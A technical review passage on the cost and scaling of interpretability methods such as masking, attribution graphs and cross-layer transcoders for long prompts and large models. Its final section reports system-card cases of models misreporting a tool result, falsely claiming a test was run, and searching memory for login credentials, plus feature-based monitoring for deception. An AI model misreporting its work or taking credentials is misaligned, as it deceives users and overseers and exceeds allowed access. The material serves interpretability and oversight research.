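The adaptive algorithm chooses which 7,500 features to expand, so expanding a low percentage of them isn't necessarily a problem. If the answer depends on one sentence in a long document, most features elsewhere are irrelevant. But if the model combines facts from many places, the 7,500-feature cap may leave out some of the paths. A researcher could check this by raising the cap and seeing whether the main paths change.

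Masking could also shorten the prompt before the researcher builds a graph. If the model gives the same answer when it sees only three sentences of a long document, the researcher can build a graph for those sentences in less than a minute. However, this graph explains only how the model answers the short prompt, not how it found the three sentences among thousands of others.

### Tracing attention through long contexts

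Models find the relevant passage largely through attention, and a complete record of attention is too big to store for long prompts. At 100,000 tokens, one head's attention pattern contains 10 billion numbers, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. The 1,024 heads in the running example would take up about 20 terabytes.

Rosser and colleagues avoid this with Stream, which keeps only the strongest links:

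1. Divide the prompt into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence.
2. For each block, divide the text it can attend to into k regions, keep those with the strongest attention scores, and divide them again. Repeat until only k blocks remain.
3. Run the model with attention restricted to these blocks, and search for the smallest k at which it still produces the same next two tokens.

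As the prompt gets longer, the time for the search in step 2 grows only slightly faster than the length, and the memory grows in proportion to the length. Each run takes less time than two ordinary forward passes. At 100,000 tokens, finding k by repeated halving would take about 12 runs, or less time than 24 forward passes.

The longest tests used 20,000 tokens. When Gemma 3 1B had to find a fact hidden in irrelevant text, Stream removed 90–96% of the attention links and the model still retrieved the fact. Stream removed 97–99% of the links on reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Rosser and colleagues also traced the route from the hidden fact to the output in a prompt of only 1,000 tokens, by comparing a run that succeeded with k = 6 to one that failed with k = 3.

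Matching two tokens is a weak test, because many different sets of links might produce the same two. Different heads also stood out as important at different lengths, which Rosser and colleagues see as a reason for further research. Stream covers only attention, so it shows where information could have travelled but not what the MLPs did with it.

Another approach is to train the model to use fewer links. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a preliminary test on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a limit of 8,192 tokens. After further training on 5 billion tokens, the model used about 0.4% of its attention links. It still predicted text about as well as a version without this restriction and could retrieve facts from long contexts. The paper describes interpretability at 64,000–128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

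*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists this extra training as the main limitation of the approach. In the running example, training on 5 billion tokens would take about a week on one GPU. The resulting explanations describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

### Explaining a long output

Most of the methods so far explain one token or one overall score, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The usual solution is to keep the written response fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

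F = sum over the response's tokens of log p(token | prompt and all earlier tokens).

A single forward pass gives the probability of every token in a response, so masking methods can explain each sentence separately using the same runs. Gradient methods need another backward pass for each target. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token output one token at a time.

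Explaining only the final answer takes less time but can be misleading. If the model has copied a number from the prompt into its reasoning, the answer may depend directly on the copy and barely on the original. Pan and colleagues observed this in a retrieval task with Qwen3-8B. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%, while the proportion of relevant prompt tokens among the top-scoring 10% fell from 26% to below 10%.

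Their method, FlashTrace, solves both problems. It treats a span of output tokens as a single target by adding up their internal vectors. If a head gives a certain word an attention weight of 0.3 for one output token and 0.1 for another, FlashTrace multiplies the word's vector once by 0.4 instead of once by each weight. The word's score is the amount by which the span's total vector would shrink without this contribution, or zero if it wouldn't shrink.

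FlashTrace works backwards from the answer. It first scores the text that led to the answer, including the reasoning, and then scores the text that led to the high-scoring reasoning tokens. Each step takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and the method was over 130 times as fast as existing ones. But the scores measure how much information flows from a word, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from the word's causal effect. The scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a word made the response less likely.

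*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds signs to the scores. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a masked version, then divides the difference in F among the masked tokens in one backward pass. It uses the average slope between the two runs, whereas an ordinary gradient gives the slope at one point. For example, if two signals rise from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3 and the model multiplies them, the product rises by 6. DeltaTrace multiplies each signal's change by the average of the other, which gives 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3. Like Shapley values, the scores add up exactly to the total change but don't show the interaction between the two signals separately.

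DeltaTrace takes roughly as much computation as five forward passes, including recalculating activations, and its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, it took 11.4 seconds in total, compared with 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace with one step. It found more of the relevant text than FlashTrace in all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. In the hardest of these, where the model had to retrieve eight items, the 10% of tokens that DeltaTrace ranked highest contained only 14% of the relevant text, not much more than a random selection would. On questions that combine facts from several articles, it found all the necessary sentences 85% of the time, while an older method did so 88% of the time.

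### Links between reasoning steps

Other methods show how the steps in a response depend on one another. AttriCoT, by Wei and colleagues, divides the prompt and the response into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, measures how the log-probability of every later unit changes, and fits a linear function to the results. A text of 10,000 tokens with 400 sentences takes about 400 runs, or 3 minutes in the running example, and gives scores for nearly 80,000 pairs of sentences. Prefix caching could halve this time, because the text before the removed sentence stays the same.

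On mathematical problems, AttriCoT was 3–19% more faithful than the best version of Thought Anchors, a 2025 method that also masks each sentence in turn. Doubling the number of runs by removing pairs of sentences improved the result by less than 1%. A linear function can't represent interactions between sentences, so this small improvement doesn't mean that they are unimportant.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the backward search to conversations in which an AI agent takes many turns. Scoring all earlier turns at once often finds a recent turn that repeats information and misses the original source. Tokengeist traces each intermediate turn back through its own context. On a benchmark of agent conversations, this raised the proportion of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two scoring methods. It also raised the proportion from 40% to 77% for a simple text-similarity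 search that doesn't look inside the model. Much of the benefit therefore comes from tracing back turn by turn, whichever scoring method is used.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, limits reasoning traces to 2,048 tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) allows 16,384 tokens in total but leaves out traces that caused the attribution software to run out of memory, so the longest traces are the most likely to be missing from its results.

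Attribution scores can also be useful without a complete explanation. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang et al., 2026) used them to choose which segments of long reasoning texts a model should learn from, which made its answers more accurate and efficient.

All these methods explain why the model assigns a high probability to a response it has already generated. They don't show what it would have generated if part of the prompt or an earlier step had been different. To find out, a researcher has to sample new continuations, usually many for each change because the output is partly random. Sampling 100 continuations for each of 400 sentences produces 40,000 new texts, compared with 400 forward passes for AttriCoT. The model also has to generate each text one token at a time, which is much slower than scoring a finished text in a single pass.

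## How the costs grow with the size of the model

Each run takes more computation on a larger model, but an interaction method needs no more runs to explain the same prompt. For circuit methods, the computation grows further because a larger model has more connections to examine. The table compares the running example with the two larger Llama 3 models on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and the one with 405 billion has 126 layers and a width of 16,384.

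| GPU time | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.04 seconds | 0.35 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Exact interactions among ten variables | 42 seconds | 6 minutes | 35 minutes |
| ProxySPEX on every token | 14 minutes | 2 hours | 11 hours |
| EAP | 0.16 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 38 seconds |
| ACDC | 18 hours | 162 days | 25 years |
| Capped attribution graph, without training | 5 minutes | 44 minutes | 4.2 hours |

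The larger models don't fit on one chip, so several chips would share this computing time. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model and 810 gigabytes for the largest one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require at least two H100s for the first model and eleven for the second.

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its parameters but computation only for the active ones. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token, so a masked run takes about as much computation as it would in an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters.

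### Explaining a model behind an API

Masking methods don't need the model's weights, so anyone who can send masked prompts and read a suitable number from each answer can use them. Kang and colleagues applied one to GPT-4o mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released. In the altered trolley problem, they used the logit of "true" as the value function. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. With the settings from their other experiments, a 50-word text takes more than 20,000 requests.

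For a 1,000-token prompt, ProxySPEX sends about 20 million tokens in total. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the explanation costs $20.

The main obstacle is that many APIs return only text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. If masking pushes "true" off that list, the user has no value for v(S). Longer answers are harder still, because the user has to supply the model's whole original response and the API has to score it. A reasoning model also writes a hidden chain of thought before it answers, and the probability of the answer depends on that text.

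A user can work around this by sampling. If the model answers "true" in 50 of 100 attempts, the estimated probability is 0.5, with a typical error of 0.05. That error is far too large for computing exact interactions, because in a dividend of order 10 it grows to 32 × 0.05 = 1.6, which exceeds the largest possible difference between two probabilities, 1.

Sampling error affects methods that average over many masks much less. With 20,000 random masks and a single answer to each, the sampling error in a Fourier coefficient is at most 0.5 ÷ √20,000, or about 0.004. Malmqvist's study of adjectives averaged in this way, and could include o3 because it recorded only whether each exam answer was correct. But sampling can't detect changes in the probability of rare answers. If masking a word lowers the probability of "Paris" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the log-odds fall by 4.6, but a hundred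 samples will almost certainly contain no "Paris" with or without the mask.

### Does sparsity hold in larger models?

The number of runs stays the same only if the larger model's interactions are equally sparse. The Shanghai group found no clear trend in sparsity between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, but it used only ten input variables, so it could have missed growth in the number of interactions among the other words.

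The tests with more variables used smaller models. Kang and colleagues ran SPEX on text with a 3-billion-parameter model and on an image of a dog playing with a basketball with LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. In the image, SPEX found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones between different parts of the dog, which suggests those parts were partly redundant. GPT-4o mini may be larger, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size, and one puzzle with a strong interaction among four words is weak evidence about sparsity in general.

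The conditions of the sparsity theorems concern how the output changes as more words become visible, not the number of parameters, so they could hold for a model of any size. A more capable model might respond to subtler combinations of words, or it might respond more steadily to text with some words hidden, and only measurements can show which happens.

Such measurements wouldn't take much GPU time. On the 405-billion-parameter model, ProxySPEX with 100 variables takes 1,329 runs, or 45 minutes for a 1,000-token prompt, so a hundred prompts would take 75 hours of GPU time. The researcher could then compare the R² on new masks with that of smaller models in the same family. Getting access to eleven or more H100s at once would probably be harder.

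### More edges and more memory

Patching and gradient methods need access to the model's internals. Even if an API returned every token's probability, a user couldn't overwrite an attention head's output or run a backward pass through the model.

Even with access to the model, the number of edges is a problem. It rises from 1.59 million in the running example to 39.7 million at 70 billion parameters and 391 million at 405 billion, counted in the same way as before. ACDC therefore needs 25 times as many runs for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the running example, and each run takes almost nine times as much computation.

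EAP needs no more passes than before, but multiplying signals by gradients for every edge takes as much computation as 16 forward passes in the largest model, compared with less than one in the running example. Treating every expert in a mixture-of-experts model as a separate node adds more edges. If each MLP in the running example consisted of 128 experts, the graph would have 17.9 million edges.

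Memory use also grows with model size. At 1,000 tokens, the activations for a backward pass take up about 26 gigabytes in the 70-billion-parameter model and 83 gigabytes in the largest one. Storing every component's change in output at full width would take another 85 gigabytes in the first and 533 in the second, but storing each head's 128 numbers instead reduces this to 3 and 8 gigabytes. The software also has to combine signals on one chip with gradients on another. Edge pruning stores much more, and took 32 H100s even for a model with 13 billion parameters.

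### The cost of training a cross-layer transcoder

Attribution graphs also require a large one-off computation to train a transcoder for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on two Gemma 2 models, assuming the GPUs run at half their maximum speed. The last row of the table is extrapolated from these estimates.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
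|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |
| 70 billion parameters (extrapolated) | 17 million | 13 billion | about 4 × 10²³ | about 220,000 |

The compute rises steeply partly because each CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. In a model with 32 layers, a feature in the first layer has 32 decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one. With F features per layer and L layers, the total is

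F × L × (L + 1) ÷ 2.

A cross-layer transcoder with F features in each of L layers has L(L+1)/2 × F decoder vectors, because each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later layer. This is 528 × F for 32 layers and 2,080 × F for 64, so doubling the depth nearly quadruples the number of decoder vectors. Per-layer transcoders have only one decoder vector per feature, or L × F in total.

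Each feature also has one encoder vector, and training takes about six operations per parameter and token. This gives

operations ≈ 6 × tokens × features × width × [(L + 1) ÷ 2 + 1].

The formula's results for the two Gemma models, which have 26 and 42 layers and widths of 2,304 and 3,584, are about 5% above the published estimates. By the same formula, the CLT for Gemma 2 9B would have about 400 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as the model itself.

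Between the two Gemma models, compute grew almost with the square of the model's size, and extending this trend to 70 billion parameters gives 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Extending the trends in features and tokens instead, and putting the results into the formula, gives 4.8 × 10²³. Either figure could be well off, because two estimates are a weak basis for a trend. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. With the same numbers of features and tokens, a CLT for the 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly 10²⁴ operations.

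Training the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a 70-billion-parameter model would take 4 × 10²³ operations, or about nine days on a thousand H100s. Training the model itself on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the CLT adds about 6%. A developer could afford this, but few academic groups could.

### Cheaper ways to train a replacement

Outside the large companies, most CLTs are for small models. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for GPT-2-style models with about 178 million parameters and also studied Llama-3.2-1B. They say CLT studies are scarce because CLTs are hard to train at scale. They also had to repeat the one-off training, because they compared models trained on different mixtures of languages and each model needed its own CLT.

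Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, present an open-source library that makes this training more practical. It reduces the cost in several ways:

- **Sparse decoding:** the software adds up only the active features' decoder vectors. It switches to this automatically once few enough features are active, at about 20 to 100 per token in their tests, depending on the size of the CLT.
- **Feature sharding:** each GPU stores and trains a different part of the features, so no GPU has to hold the whole CLT.
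- **Compressed activations:** the software saves the model's activations once, at low precision, and reuses them. For Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced the storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

With this library, training a CLT with about one million features for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The formula above gives about 20 GPU-hours if the chips run at half their maximum speed. Moving data between chips and from storage may account for much of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, for each chip, training a CLT takes as many operations as training per-layer transcoders but L times as much network traffic. Estimates that count only arithmetic operations may therefore be several times too low for groups without highly optimised software.

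For a model with 80 layers, per-layer transcoders would take about a twentieth of the compute of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with the same number of features. But Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT needs fewer features to reach the same quality, and that CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders or better with equal training compute. The saving is therefore smaller for someone who wants the same quality. Sparse decoding could further favor CLTs, since it could cut their total compute by a factor of up to L/2, where L is the number of layers.

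### Using the model's own neurons

A researcher can also avoid the one-off computation by building the graph from the model's own MLP neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did for Gemma 3 27B in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They treated each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, and kept only the strongest activations.

Earlier work found that neurons can in some settings give circuits as sparse and faithful as those made of learned features. A later comparison of neuron graphs with transcoder graphs of the same model showed that many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, with similar encoder and decoder vectors. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model. At least in these layers, a transcoder mostly reproduces neurons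 the model already has, despite the compute it requires.

The increase may be due to the width of the transcoders rather than to neurons becoming easier to interpret as models grow. The transcoders had the same width for every model, so the larger models had more neurons per transcoder feature. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained wider transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations from neuron-like features fell from 25% at 32,000 features to 13% at one million.

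Transcoders also capture some specific patterns that neurons miss. For pairs of words that often occur together, the best transcoder feature responded to the right pair in 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, though, neurons responded to the right pair in 20% of cases, perhaps because a mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons. Neurons are also harder to interpret at weaker activations, where they respond to several unrelated things.

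The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. With a small trained correction, the strongest neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but they reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately. Neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from the best transcoders. In a search for features related to distress in Gemma 3 27B, a language model selected the neurons that seemed relevant from a neuron graph. This shows that the graph contains interpretable neurons, but it is weak evidence that the whole graph is easy to read, because those neurons were selected.

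Shabalin and Piotrowski also built preliminary graphs for three mixture-of-experts models: Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen3.5-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Neurons are particularly attractive for these models because a transcoder would have to imitate all the experts in a layer.

### An illustrative break-even

Suppose a developer wants to explain many 1,000-token prompts to the 70-billion-parameter model. ProxySPEX on every token takes 2.82 × 10¹⁸ operations per prompt. A capped attribution graph takes 1.06 × 10¹⁸, but first requires a CLT. The number of prompts that repays the training is

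4 × 10²³ ÷ (2.82 × 10¹⁸ − 1.06 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 230,000.

This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Prompts needed to repay training |
|---|---|
| None | 230,000 |
| Running example instead of the larger model, with the CLT cost for Gemma 2 9B | 34,000 |
| Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features | 11,000 |
| Backward passes take a tenth of the compute | 150,000 |
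| ProxySPEX masks 100 larger pieces instead of 1,000 tokens | never |

In the last case, ProxySPEX needs 1,329 runs, fewer than the graph's 7,500 backward passes, so the difference grows with each additional prompt.

The break-even number of prompts rises roughly in proportion to model size, because the compute needed for training grows with about the square of the size, while the compute saved per prompt grows only in proportion to it. If someone publishes the transcoder, other researchers can use it without repeating the training and need compute only for the graphs.

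Human time matters more than the costs above. If an experienced person needs two hours to interpret a graph, 230,000 graphs take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. A developer could reach the break-even point only by automating most of the interpretation. In practice, a developer would train a CLT to learn about the model's internal steps, which ProxySPEX can't reveal when applied to the input.

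### Why a smaller model can't always stand in

Hanna and Ameisen found that conclusions from a small model may not apply to a larger one, even within the same family. In their task of choosing between "a" and "an" before a word such as "accountant", Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose the more common "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was correct. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of the same planning features, but far fewer of them were active when the models made mistakes.

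The models also differed in longer-range planning. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance and wrote the rest of the line to fit it. The Qwen-3 models often identified the rhyme ahead of time, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that they shaped the preceding words around it. A graph of a smaller model may therefore lack a mechanism that is important in a larger one. The study had transcoders only for models of up to 14 billion parameters, so Hanna and Ameisen could test the 32-billion-parameter model's behaviour but not trace its circuits.

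### The largest models tested

The table lists the largest models in published studies of each method. Developers may have used some of these methods on larger models without publishing the results.

| Method | Largest model | Needs weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interactions among ten variables | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | no |
| KernelSHAP | o3 (size undisclosed); Llama-3-70B | no |
| SPEX | GPT-4o mini (size undisclosed) | no |
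| ProxySPEX | Llama-3.1-8B, on attention heads | only for heads |
| ACDC | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | yes |
| EAP-IG | Llama-3-8B | yes |
| Edge pruning | CodeLlama-13B | yes |
| Graphs from per-layer transcoders | Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | yes |
| Graphs from neurons | Gemma 3 27B; preliminary graphs for mixture-of-experts models | yes |
| Graphs from CLTs | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) | yes |
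| Graphs from crosscoders | Claude Opus 4.6 (size undisclosed) | yes |

The table doesn't rank the methods by how well they scale. ProxySPEX would run on far larger models than the one listed, whereas ACDC would be hard to run on them. EAP-IG would also take little computation on a model with 405 billion parameters, but its scores were already poor on single exam questions in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

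### What developers have done with frontier models

The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model released in February. The graphs used weakly causal crosscoders, which are similar to CLTs, but their features reconstruct the residual stream at several layers instead of the MLPs' outputs. Anthropic made the graphs only for selected transcripts.

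In one case, a software tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which raised the question of whether the model meant to mislead the user. The attribution graph contained two competing paths. One led from the tool's result to an "ends in 92" feature. The stronger one led from an "ends in 91" feature in the description of the program, where the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool.

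Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from this earlier calculation rather than from an intention to deceive. But the deception features became active after the model wrote 491, and other methods also suggested that the model then recognised its statement as false. The graph therefore helped explain where the number came from, but it didn't settle how the model regarded its answer. The published account doesn't describe an experiment that switches off the "ends in 91" feature to confirm the explanation.

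Later system cards describe methods that take less computation per transcript. For its April card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features from a sparse autoencoder to search training transcripts for signs of deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts. It flagged a transcript if one of these features was unusually active. This check requires little more than a forward pass, whereas a capped graph takes thousands of passes for a single output and so can't be used to screen large numbers of transcripts.

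However, researchers can't tell what causes a behaviour just by seeing which features are active. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials while an "unsafe and risky code" feature was active. Strengthening and suppressing the feature both made the search less likely. The model refused to continue more often when the feature was strengthened, and tried ordinary solutions instead when it was suppressed.

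Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses another approach to analyze the model's internals. A trained network called a natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a written description, and a Claude model uses these descriptions to investigate transcripts that monitoring has flagged. In one case, the model being analyzed claimed to have tested a game strategy, but the descriptions indicated that it had never run the test. Such descriptions are much quicker to read than a graph, but they don't identify the components that produced the claim.

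Developers can use all these methods because they have the weights, the chips and the training data. They can also reuse some tools on a model when its weights change. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and found that it worked about equally well on other snapshots.

Outside researchers can use the same methods on open-weight models, within the limits of their hardware and the available transcoders. For a closed model, they can only change the input and observe the output. This is sometimes enough to test a developer's explanation. If Opus 4.6 reported 491 because it had calculated the answer from the program's description, then hiding that description should make it report the tool's 492. An outsider could check this with a few dozen requests.
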